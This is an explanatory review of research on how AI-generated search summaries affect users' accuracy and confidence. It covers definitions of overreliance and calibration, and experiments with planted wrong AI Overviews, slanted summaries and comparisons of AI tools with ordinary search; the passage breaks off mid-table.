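# Overreliance on AI-generated search answers: effects on users' accuracy and confidence

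## AI answers in search, and how accuracy, confidence and overreliance are measured

An AI summary is an answer that a language model writes and a search engine places on its results page, usually above the links. Google's version, the AI Overview, is probably the one most people have seen. A person can read the summary, accept its conclusion and leave without opening a website.

Whether people end up better informed this way depends on their accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly after searching, and their confidence, how sure they say they are of their answers. These can change separately, and researchers worry about people growing surer while getting more answers wrong. Researchers have looked for this pattern using mock results pages, comparisons of whole search tools, deliberately planted AI errors, browsing records and audits of the AI summaries.

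### From query to answer

A language model without search writes from patterns learned in training, so its answer may be out of date and has no source page. Search companies address these problems with retrieval-augmented generation. The software runs a search, then gives the model the question and extracts from the retrieved pages, and the model uses them to write one answer with links. In its guide for website owners, Google says its search engine works this way, and that the ranking system that orders the ordinary links also retrieves the pages used for the answer.

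AI search usually turns one query into several, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may run extra simultaneous searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. The summary can therefore combine pages from searches the person never typed. The search may return a poor page, an extract may leave out a qualification in the next sentence, or the model may misstate a good extract. Grounding refers to whether the cited pages support what the summary says, which they sometimes don't.

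The AI summary is only partly a digest of the links printed below it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected AI Overviews along with the first page of links for the same queries, and 29.8% of the websites that the AI Overviews cited did not appear among those links. Few readers would guess that comparing the summary with the links partly means checking it against different sources, though that may be a good thing.

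The older format, the link list, shows ranked links, each with a short extract. If someone searches for how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, one extract may give one day and another four. The person sees that the sources disagree, sees who they are (a food agency, a recipe blog) and has to choose. An AI summary may give a single figure, and it shows the disagreement only if the model includes it. Many people take the first extract on a link list without comparing sources, but the disagreement is still visible on the page.

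Checking the sources of an AI Overview takes an extra step. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that Google highlights up to three sources beside the text on a desktop screen, but a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more". Unlike chatbot users, people searching Google don't choose to consult the AI. In mid-2026, Google told users on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that they could not switch the feature off, though they could use a "Web" filter after each search to get plain links. It also warned there that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advised people to check important information in more than one place.

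### Products and reach

Direct answers on results pages are older than language models. Google launched featured snippets in 2014, according to the marketing site shno.co. A featured snippet is a passage copied from one web page and shown above the links. AI Overviews instead combine material from several sources, according to TechTarget.

Microsoft added a language model to its search engine in February 2023 with Bing Chat, which it renamed Microsoft Copilot later that year. Google began rolling out AI Overviews to US users on 14 May 2024. AI Mode, which has its own tab in Google Search, followed in 2025. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as replacing the ranked list with generated prose and letting the user ask follow-up questions.

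In his May 2026 speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion (Pichai, 2026). Monthly users may not use these features often, so the share of searches that produce an AI summary is a better guide to exposure. Estimates of that share range from about 14% to about 48%.

Most of that spread comes from what the researchers counted. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found AI Overviews on about 18% of their Google searches. They collected the results pages some weeks later, in April, so the figure is approximate. The share looked much higher in January and February 2026, when Agarwal and Sen recorded the searches of about a thousand US desktop Chrome users and found AI Overviews on roughly 42% (*Google AI Overviews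 and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports similar figures from commercial trackers that summer, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush.

Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for only 13.7% of queries in March and April 2026, but they ran a list of 55,393 trending queries through Google rather than recording a group of people's own searches. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of all others. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), which ran 11,372 queries in each of seven countries, found a similar pattern, with AI answers appearing for 49% of questions, 16% of statements and 4% of searches for a particular website. About half of the health queries returned one. People therefore see AI answers most often when they have a question that can be answered rightly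 or wrongly, and an average over all searches understates this exposure.

Searches for big brand names used to be an exception, but most now show AI Overviews. The search-data company Ahrefs checked the names of 100 global brands each week. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that AI Overviews appeared on 5 of 98 usable results on 1 July 2026 and on 63 of 100 by 30 September. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode remains smaller, at 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026.

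In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025, 65% said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 13% were not sure how often they did. In February 2026, 60% said they ever read them, ranging from 72% of adults under 30 to 38% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*.

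### Overreliance and underreliance

A person who reads an AI answer can make an error in two ways, by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one.

| | The user accepts it | The user rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance, if the user could have done better | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance and underreliance are both actions, whereas trust is a state of mind. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction between overreliance and trust, and hold that the two are only loosely linked. For example, someone in a hurry may copy an answer from a tool they barely trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues trace the pairing of overreliance and underreliance to a 1997 typology of automation by Parasuraman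 and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse.

Not all researchers apply the condition in the lower left cell. In their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe overreliance simply as accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, even a person who didn't know the answer and couldn't check it overrelies by accepting a wrong one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines overreliance as trusting an AI that performs worse than the user would alone. This narrower definition fits the practical question better, because accepting an error reduces accuracy only if the person could otherwise have reached a better answer. People using a search engine can usually look for one in the pages it links to.

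*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a strict way to apply the narrower definition. The person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Overreliance is a switch from a right first answer to a wrong AI answer. Underreliance is sticking with a wrong first answer after seeing a right one from the AI. Researchers can then compute two rates, one for each kind of opportunity:

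- overreliance rate = switches to the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong
- underreliance rate = refusals to switch ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's works well in a laboratory, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. The method suits search badly because an AI summary sits at the top of the page, and people often read it before they have an answer of their own. Asking for a first answer would also change the task, since people who have just committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. Search experiments therefore tend to show some people the AI summary and others only links, and use the links-only group to estimate how the first group would have done without the summary. This comparison measures the summary's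 average effect but can't show which questions a particular person would have answered correctly without it.

These rates depend on the set of cases used as the divisor. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered quiz questions with two AI systems to consult, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while the AI misled them 1.7% of the times they had started out right. Underreliance was the more common error, but the overreliance rate rose above 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, so a low average can hide situations where overreliance is much more frequent. With a more reliable AI, total harm from overreliance can fall even if people become more credulous, because there are fewer wrong answers to accept.

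### Why deferring can be sensible

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a person answering 100 questions alone would get 70 right, while an AI gets 90 right. If the person accepts every AI answer, they also score 90. Suppose that alone, they would have correctly answered four of the ten questions the AI gets wrong. Those four are overreliance by the narrow definition. But the person also gets 24 questions right that they would have got wrong alone, so the net gain is 20, and it would be odd to call the habit a failure because of the four.

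The person could still raise their score to 94 by accepting the 90 right answers and rejecting the four wrong ones they knew enough to catch. To do that, they would have to notice which answers seem suspicious. Checking also takes time, which might be worth more than the extra points when the question is about lawns, but not when it is about drug doses.

How often people follow an AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. If the person overrides the AI exactly when it is wrong, and corrects it, every final answer is right, but if they override it only when it is right, just a third of the final answers are right. The rate at which a person follows the AI determines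 their accuracy only at the extreme, where someone who always follows it is exactly as accurate as the AI.

To measure overreliance, experimenters arrange for the AI to give wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell poor judgment from sensible delegation. They asked participants about small visual details in films, which their language model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would almost never help. This method gives a clean measure of whether people catch mistakes. It doesn't quite show that accepting them was foolish, because participants are used to tools that are usually right and nobody tells them that this one isn't. It also can't show how often people would meet such errors in ordinary searches.

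### Putting numbers on confidence

Three quantities do most of the work when people state their confidence as a percentage:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions asked
- overconfidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy
- discrimination = mean confidence on right answers − mean confidence on wrong answers

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a perfectly calibrated person gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of those answers are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The overconfidence gap is a rough test of calibration. It is positive when a person is more confident than their accuracy justifies and negative when they are less confident.

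A hypothetical person answers ten questions using a list of links and reports being 80% sure of each answer. Eight answers are right, so accuracy is 80% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. The same person then answers ten equally hard questions with an AI summary on the page, again reporting 80% confidence each time, and gets five right. The gap is now 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. Because confidence stayed the same, a study that recorded only confidence would have missed the effect.

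Discrimination is 0 in both rounds because this person is 80% confident in right and wrong answers alike. If, in the second round, they were instead 90% confident in each of the five right answers and 70% confident in each of the five wrong ones, mean confidence would still be 80% and the gap still 30 points, but discrimination would be 20 points. They would be just as overconfident overall but considerably better off, because they could use their doubts to choose which answers to recheck. An AI summary could worsen either the gap or discrimination without changing the other. If it makes every answer sound equally finished, discrimination is the more important one to measure.

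An average gap between confidence and accuracy can also hide individual errors. If half of a group is 20 points overconfident and the other half is 20 points underconfident, the mean gap is 0 even though nobody is calibrated. Letting people answer "I don't know" complicates measurement further. Someone who attempts six questions out of ten and gets five right has an accuracy of 50% over the questions asked and 83% over those attempted. Both figures are valid, but a tool that leads people to attempt more questions may move them in opposite directions. The gap is meaningful only if confidence and accuracy are measured over the same questions.

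Many studies ask for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 instead. Accuracy can't be subtracted from such a rating until the rating is converted to a percentage, and there is no correct rule for doing that. If 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, with even steps between, a rating of 6 means about 83%. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right half the time, 1 could reasonably mean 50%, and a 6 would then mean about 92%. Someone who rated their confidence at 6 and got 85% of such questions right would be slightly underconfident by the first rule and overconfident by the second. A 7-point scale therefore can't measure the size of the overconfidence gap, though it can still show whether confidence rose while accuracy fell, and whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

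Rated trust is a person's opinion of a response, which can differ from their confidence in their own answer. Li and Aral asked 4,927 people how far they agreed that a search response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, each on a 7-point scale. A person may think poorly of a summary but be certain of their own answer because they already knew it or looked it up elsewhere, or may think well of the summary but be unsure that they understood it. In Pew's August 2025 survey, only 6% of people who had seen AI summaries trusted them a lot, and 53% had at least some trust. These figures are not evidence that people treat the answers cautiously when they have a question to answer. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from recent experiments that trust ratings do not measure whether people rely on AI at the right moments.

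Studies in this area often report odds ratios and 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. If one group gets eight of ten answers right (odds of 4 to 1) and another gets five of ten right (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio for the second group relative to the first is 0.25. The odds are three quarters lower, but the share of right answers is only 37.5% lower (50% rather than 80%). A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. It does not measure how confident searchers feel. For five right answers out of ten, the interval runs from roughly 24% to 76%.

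## Experiments that control what the summary on a results page says

In these experiments, researchers build the results page, decide what the box at the top says, and randomly assign people to see different versions. Because the assignment is random, the page is the likely cause if one group answers less accurately than another. In most of the experiments, researchers ask participants whether a medical treatment works. Few people know the answer beforehand, and researchers can take the correct answer from a Cochrane review, which pools the clinical evidence on a treatment.

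### Biased link lists

The method is older than AI summaries. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students about ten treatments, five that help and five that don't. The students chose between "helps", "does not help" and "inconclusive", and "inconclusive" always counted as wrong. They answered two questions without search results. For each of the other eight, they saw ten links, with eight supporting the right answer and two the wrong one, or the reverse. They could open the pages but couldn't enter their own queries.

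Students who saw no results were right 43% of the time. Lists that leaned toward the correct answer raised this to 65%, and lists that leaned toward an incorrect one lowered it to 23%, with standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%, so students given the latter did worse than chance. They also chose the exact opposite of the truth nearly twice as often as students who saw no results (38% against 20%).

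Real search engines have returned results similar to this eight-to-two split. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier count in which about 81% of the top ten results for treatment queries said that the treatment helped. Students given a mostly incorrect list still had two correct links, one of which was always in the top three.

Students who knew more about a treatment seemed somewhat less likely to be misled. When the list of results leaned toward the wrong answer, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The researchers chose the cutoff between the two groups after looking at the data, so this difference is tentative. Even the more knowledgeable students did no better than students who had seen no results.

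### Featured snippets

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) tested whether a single prominent answer could mislead people the way a list with eight bad links can. They recruited 96 people in the UK and used four of the ten treatments from the 2017 experiment. For each treatment, participants said whether it works, looked at a results page, and answered again. On the plain page, five of the ten extracts supported the right answer and five the wrong one. On the other pages, a featured snippet at the top gave the right answer, the wrong answer, or whichever answer contradicted the participant's first answer.

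| Page | Right before | Right after | Confidence before (1–7) | Confidence after (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain links | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| Right featured snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.54 | 4.89 |
| Wrong featured snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.36 | 4.89 |
| Contradicting featured snippet | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.53 | 4.57 |

Wrong snippets roughly halved the share of right answers. On average, people were exactly as confident after a wrong snippet as after a right one, though less than half as accurate. They also rated wrong snippets as more credible than right ones (8.5 versus 6.8 on an 11-point scale).

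The published significance tests need to be read with care because they seem to count each participant ten times, once for every extract on the page. For the wrong snippet, the paper reports a test statistic of about 226, more than twice the maximum that 96 pairs of answers can produce. But the percentages alone are enough to support the main result. The number of people with the right answer fell from 60 to 31, and a net loss of 29 out of 96 is too large to put down to chance, however many people switched in each direction. The net gain of 14 from a right snippet is less certain.

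The task also differed from ordinary searching in two ways that probably biased the findings in opposite directions. Participants had to rate the credibility of every extract, so they paid more attention to the lower results than most searchers would. But they couldn't open any of the pages, which is how a doubtful searcher would normally check.

In a follow-up, *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) studied questions with no right answer. They recruited 182 people without strong views on school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw a featured snippet arguing for or against, above a balanced set of links that, unlike those in the earlier study, worked. On a 7-point scale of agreement, people who saw a snippet in favour moved 0.55 points towards agreeing, and people who saw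 one against moved 0.28 points the other way. The difference between the two groups was 0.70 standard deviations, which is fairly large for the effect of one paragraph.

Many participants also adopted the snippet's line of argument. Of 99 people who hadn't already used the same kind of reasoning (moral, economic and so on), 32 used it afterwards. Bink and colleagues compared this 32% with a chance level of one in seven, because their scheme has seven kinds of argument. That benchmark is doubtful, because it assumes people are as likely to think of an ecological argument about school uniforms as a moral one. Participants' comments don't suggest carelessness, since several weighed up sources or criticised the snippet, but the group as a whole still moved towards the snippet's view.

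### A wrong AI Overview above the links

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI summaries. They recruited 261 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each person one of three questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, melatonin helps with jet lag, or traction helps low back pain. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three pages.

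On the plain page, participants typed their own queries and got a list of working links to real websites. The AI Overview page added a summary above the links, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote from the extracts. The researchers instructed the model to give the wrong answer when a participant tried to get a direct answer to the assigned question. The last page kept this overview and added a copilot that asked participants how they would judge a source but declined to answer the medical question. After searching, all participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

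| | Link list | AI Overview | AI Overview with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Odds ratio against the link list (95% interval) | – | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.55) | 0.49 (0.25 to 0.98) |
| Mean confidence (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened per person | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Accuracy was 23 percentage points lower with the wrong overview on the page than with links alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 37 points, so accuracy was clearly lower, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

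The odds ratio of 0.26 makes the effect look larger than it is. People gave 35 right and 46 wrong answers with the overview, against 58 right and 30 wrong with the links, so the share of right answers fell by about a third. Those counts give an odds ratio of 0.39. Bink and colleagues adjusted the 0.26 figure for the question each person got and for how familiar the topic was. Adjusting for something that strongly predicts the answer, as the question did here, tends to push an odds ratio further from 1 even when the groups are evenly matched.

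On the other hand, the harm from reading a wrong overview may be greater than the 23-point difference. The model gave the wrong answer only when someone's query asked for the answer directly. People who searched less directly could have seen an overview without the wrong answer, but they are still counted in the 43.2%.

#### Confidence

Mean confidence was almost the same with the overview as with the links. The adjusted difference was −0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.21, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of a third of a point, but not with a large rise. In the 2022 experiment, people ended up about half a point more confident after a wrong snippet than after plain links, possibly because the plain page was evenly split and left them undecided.

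Confidence fell much less than accuracy. The size of the overconfidence gap depends on how the 7-point confidence ratings are converted to percentages, but its growth can be estimated fairly well. If 1 means 0% sure and 7 means 100%, mean confidence was 72% with the links and 71% with the overview, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 percentage points to 28. If 1 means 50% sure, the gap grew from 20 points to 42. The increase is about 22 points under either conversion because nearly all of it comes from the drop in accuracy.

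The published averages don't show discrimination, so it remains unknown whether the people who answered wrongly felt any less sure than the rest.

#### No group saw a correct overview

The experiment measures the effect of a wrong summary. It can't show the net effect of real AI Overviews, because no group saw a correct summary. Estimating that would also require the gain from a correct summary and the share of summaries that are wrong. The 2022 experiment included both correct and wrong snippets, and the loss from a wrong one (30 points) was about twice the gain from a correct one (15 points). Those figures are only a rough guide to AI summaries, because the snippets were passages copied from web pages and shown on a results page where nothing could be clicked.

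The stakes were also artificial. Participants earned £1 for a task that the researchers expected to take seven minutes, and they didn't choose the question. Someone with back pain who is about to pay for traction might search for longer.

The Gemini model in this experiment is now well behind the best ones, but that matters less here than in most AI research. The researchers told the model to give a wrong answer, so the result doesn't depend on how often it would have made a mistake on its own. A newer model might still word a wrong answer more persuasively.

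### The pull of "yes"

Accuracy varied more by question than by results page. Across all three pages combined, 89.4% of people who got the melatonin question correctly answered that it helps with jet lag. Only 41.7% of those who got the antioxidants question and 32.6% of those who got the traction question correctly answered that the treatment doesn't help with the condition they were asked about.

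Only nine of the 85 people who were asked the melatonin question got it wrong. About two thirds of the 85 would have had a page with the overview set to "no", so a wrong "no" can't have persuaded many people. At least 37 of the 46 wrong answers in the AI Overview group must have come from the antioxidants and traction questions, where the wrong answer was "yes".

Results on the same questions were similar in a study without planted errors. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) observed 22 people answering them with a web search engine and a chat assistant side by side. Before searching, 13 people (59%) had the right answer on traction, mostly by guessing, and mean confidence was 2.1 out of 7. Afterwards, three (14%) had the right answer, and mean confidence was 5.5.

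| Share answering correctly | Antioxidants (don't help) | Traction (doesn't help) | Melatonin (helps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogacar and colleagues: no results | 58% | 17% | 67% |
| Pogacar and colleagues: list leaning wrong | 8% | 8% | 38% |
| Pogacar and colleagues: list leaning right | 71% | 46% | 79% |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues: before searching | 64% | 59% | 55% |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues: after searching | 36% | 14% | 95% |
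| Bink and colleagues, 2026: all three pages | 42% | 33% | 89% |

The 2017 figures come from 12 people per question without results and 24 with each kind of list. Those students also had a third option, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is still clear. Even when eight of the ten links were correct, fewer than half of the students worked out that traction doesn't help.

Part of the reason is that more of the extracts on the page contained only "yes" than only "no". In the 2026 experiment, Bink and colleagues had a language model sort the extracts by the answer they contained. Depending on the page, 38% to 40% contained only "yes" and 18% to 19% contained only "no". The rest contained both answers or neither.

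People's clicks favored "yes" even more than the results did. Counting only the first click after each query, 93 clicks went to extracts that gave the answer "yes" and three to extracts that gave the answer "no". If people had clicked in proportion to the extracts shown, about 64 of those 96 clicks would have gone to "yes". Rank may explain some of the excess, since people tend to click near the top and the comparison doesn't adjust for each extract's position, but three clicks on "no" is still very few.

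The 2017 experiment also found a preference for "helps", and its design was fairer because treatments that work and treatments that don't had equal numbers of lists favoring the right answer and lists favoring the wrong one. When shown search results, students correctly judged 55% of the treatments that work and 33% of those that don't. These figures may overstate the preference, because the researchers couldn't find enough pages saying that some of the treatments fail. They made up the shortfall with pages about side effects, which are weaker evidence that a treatment doesn't work.

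A false "yes" in an AI summary tends to agree with the links below it and with what the reader hopes is true, whereas a false "no" goes against both. Two of the three questions in the 2026 experiment called for a false "yes". The 23-point loss would probably have been smaller if most of the treatments had been ones that work, and might have been larger if all had been ones that fail.

### The copilot, and who opened a result

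Bink and colleagues expected the copilot to help, and based its instructions on methods that professional fact-checkers use, such as leaving a page to find out who is behind it. Of the 92 people who had the copilot, 89 used it. On average they exchanged about five rounds of messages with it over three minutes, nearly always before they searched. Some liked being made to think, but others wanted an answer, including one who told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

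Accuracy with the copilot was 52.2%, between that of the other two groups. The difference from the link list was not significant. Its p-value of .043 is below the usual threshold of .05, but the researchers had divided that threshold by four in advance, to .0125, because they were testing four hypotheses and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. They wrote that performance with the copilot "matched baseline levels", and that the copilot may therefore help to offset the wrong overview.

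The results don't show that the copilot restored accuracy. The copilot group scored 14 points below the link list, so about three fifths of the loss remained. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 28 points worse to roughly level. To show that the copilot restored accuracy, the researchers would have needed to set beforehand the largest difference they would count as none, perhaps 5 points, and then find that the whole interval fell within that margin. A strict significance threshold reduces false positives but misses more real differences, so a non-significant result is weaker evidence that two groups are equal.

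The paper reports no test of whether the copilot group did better than the group that had the same wrong overview and no copilot. Going by the counts, the copilot group did 9 points better, but the interval runs from about 6 points worse to 24 points better, so the copilot may have given a useful benefit or none.

The researchers also read the copilot group's slightly lower confidence as a sign of more accurate self-assessment. But the adjusted difference from the link-list group was −0.22 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.19, so there may be no difference to explain.

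One reason the copilot didn't help more may be that people used it instead of searching. Only 42.4% of the people who had it opened any result, compared with 85.2% with the link list and 64.2% with the overview alone. The copilot also had no access to people's queries or results, so it couldn't detect that the overview was wrong.

The paper's own test of browsing did not detect this difference. It found no significant difference in the mean number of results opened, which was 2.00 with links, 1.88 with the overview and 1.62 with the copilot. Those means appear to cover only the people who opened at least one result, because multiplying them by the number of such people in each group (75, 52 and 39) gives a total of 311 clicks, the same total that the paper reports. Averaged over all participants, the means are 1.7, 1.2 and 0.7, so people with the copilot opened fewer than half as many results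 as people with the link list.

Among people shown a wrong overview, those who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. The mix of pages explains little of this gap. If opening a result made no difference within each group, the gap would be about 4 points instead of 22. Even so, opening results may not be the reason these people were right more often.

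But participants chose whether to click. Careful people probably click more and also answer better for other reasons. Someone who already doubts the overview also has a reason to open a website, while someone who believes it doesn't, so a click may be a sign of doubt rather than the cause of a correct answer. In the 2017 experiment, participants clicked 3.7 times per question before correct answers and 3.0 times before answers that were the opposite of the truth, but this difference is ambiguous for the same reason. To settle this, researchers would have to make a random half of the participants open a source.

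### Slanted summaries, and where they sit on the page

A summary can mislead by leaving out one side, even if every sentence in it is true. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this on 2,004 US adults. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All the pages on a topic had the same 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, placed either at the top or in the middle.

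The researchers generated the summaries entirely from the headlines and extracts on the page, so people who saw a summary had access to the same facts as the control group. Both groups also spent about the same amount of time on the page. Any difference between them therefore has to come from which information was selected and repeated in the summary.

A benefits summary made attitudes more favourable by an average of 0.38 points on a 6-point scale (95% interval 0.20 to 0.55), and a harms summary made them less favourable by 0.40 points (0.22 to 0.58). Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, well below the effect of the featured snippets on uniforms and obesity. The effects are not directly comparable, because the snippet experiment compared people pushed in opposite directions and included only people without strong views.

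Effects on what people planned to do were less consistent. A harms summary lowered people's stated likelihood of consuming the product by 0.35 points and shifted their policy views by about as much. A benefits summary shifted intentions by 0.15 points and policy views by 0.06, but both shifts could be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, the difference in strength could also be due to chance, so these results don't establish that harms summaries have the stronger effect.

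This experiment had no right answers to score, so it didn't measure accuracy or overreliance. It does bear on accuracy indirectly, because two groups who saw the same evidence moved in opposite directions from the control group, and they can't both have moved closer to the truth.

Benefits summaries had more effect on people who said they generally trusted AI, and on people who said they knew little about the issue. Participants reported their trust and knowledge after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced their answers. The page was a static picture with invented web addresses, so participants could not click on a result. They also had not chosen to look up the subject.

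The researchers varied the summary's position separately from its presence, so they could test how much being at the top of the page matters. A harms summary at the top lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more than the same summary in the middle (p = .033). For a benefits summary, the extra effect of being at the top was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. By simple arithmetic, the harms summary lowered attitudes by about half a point at the top and a quarter of a point in the middle. Position had no detectable effect on people's plans or policy views.

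The 2017 experiment on link lists also varied where the correct links appeared. When eight of the ten links were correct, students were right 70% of the time if a correct link came first and 59% if the top two links were wrong. When eight of the ten were wrong, accuracy was 23% regardless of where the first correct link appeared. Overall, the effect of rank was not significant (p = .16), but accuracy was about 42 points higher when most links were correct than when most were wrong.

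Moving an AI summary down the page might weaken its effect on users, but probably wouldn't remove it. The featured-snippet experiments can't separate the two influences, because the snippet always had both the top position and a distinctive box. Position does affect what people read next. In the 2023 experiment, only 17.6% of participants clicked on anything, and just over half of all clicks went to the page behind the snippet. Readers who follow up a summary this way are checking it against its own source.

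### Summaries in an academic search engine

People looking for research papers want sources to read rather than an answer. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested AI summaries with 30 social scientists and social science students, using a search engine for publications and datasets. Each person did two ten-minute searches and bookmarked whatever looked useful. One search used the ordinary results page, and the other added a short AI summary of the top five results above the list.

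The confidence question asked how sure people felt in deciding which results to explore further, so it doesn't measure their confidence in an answer. The mean was 5.13 out of 7 without the summary and 5.43 with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.41 to 1.01, so the summaries might have lowered confidence slightly or raised it by as much as a point. Ratings of workload, usefulness and satisfaction also favoured the summaries, but none of the differences was significant. With 30 people, only a fairly large effect would have reached significance.

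Participants opened an average of 3.8 results with the summary and 4.7 without it, a difference that could again be due to chance. Many hardly used the summaries. The page showed only the first four lines of each one, and people expanded it about once per search. Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the version without, and seven had no preference. One of those eight said the summary felt redundant because it would need checking anyway.

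The summaries contained some errors, though none were planted. Before the experiment, Schott and colleagues checked ten summaries from the model they later used, GPT-4o mini, against the titles and abstracts it had been given. Five were correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. The faults included details that weren't in the sources, guesses about how a paper related to the query, and omitted results. Since the task had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether any of these errors led someone to bookmark the wrong paper or pass over a good one.

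## Experiments that compare AI search tools with ordinary search engines

Experiments that plant an error in an AI answer measure the effect of that error, but most AI answers are right. To find out whether people do better or worse overall with AI search, researchers give one group an AI search tool and another group an ordinary search engine, then ask both groups the same questions. The AI tool writes its own answers, so the results reflect its correct answers as well as its errors, most of which the researchers did not plant.

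Comparing an AI search tool with an ordinary search engine brings an experiment closer to real use, but the tools differ in several ways at once. The AI tool words its answers differently, replies faster, shows fewer sources or none, and gets different questions wrong. If one group does better, random assignment can't show which feature of its tool was responsible. The result also depends on which questions the researchers choose. Questions the model handles well will favour the AI tool, while questions likely to mislead it will favour the search engine. Results on accuracy also date quickly because models change, though people's reactions to a fluent wrong answer may change more slowly.

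### Choosing between cars

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 90 Americans recruited in spring 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined running a delivery business. In each of five tasks, they compared two SUVs and chose the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Each task had one right answer, which took four measurements and a little arithmetic to find.

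Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in prose without citing sources. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and current AI search tools retrieve web pages before they answer, so its error rate is a poor estimate of theirs.

The first four tasks used random pairs of popular SUVs that the model usually described correctly. The fifth task gave every participant the same pair, which included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, so it appeared to have less space than the other car when it actually had more.

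People using the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per task (95% interval 1.4 to 1.9), compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine (2.8 to 4.1). On the four easy tasks, AI users were right 95.3% of the time and search users 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the fifth task, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search users, a difference of 46 percentage points (interval about 26 to 60).

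Most of the wrong choices were overreliance even by the narrow definition, which requires that the person could have done better. With the AI tool, 53% of people chose the wrong car, compared with about 7% with links.

Accuracy on the fifth task went with the number of queries people sent to the AI.

| Queries sent | People | Wrong reply, wrong choice | Right reply, right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
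| One | 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 6 |
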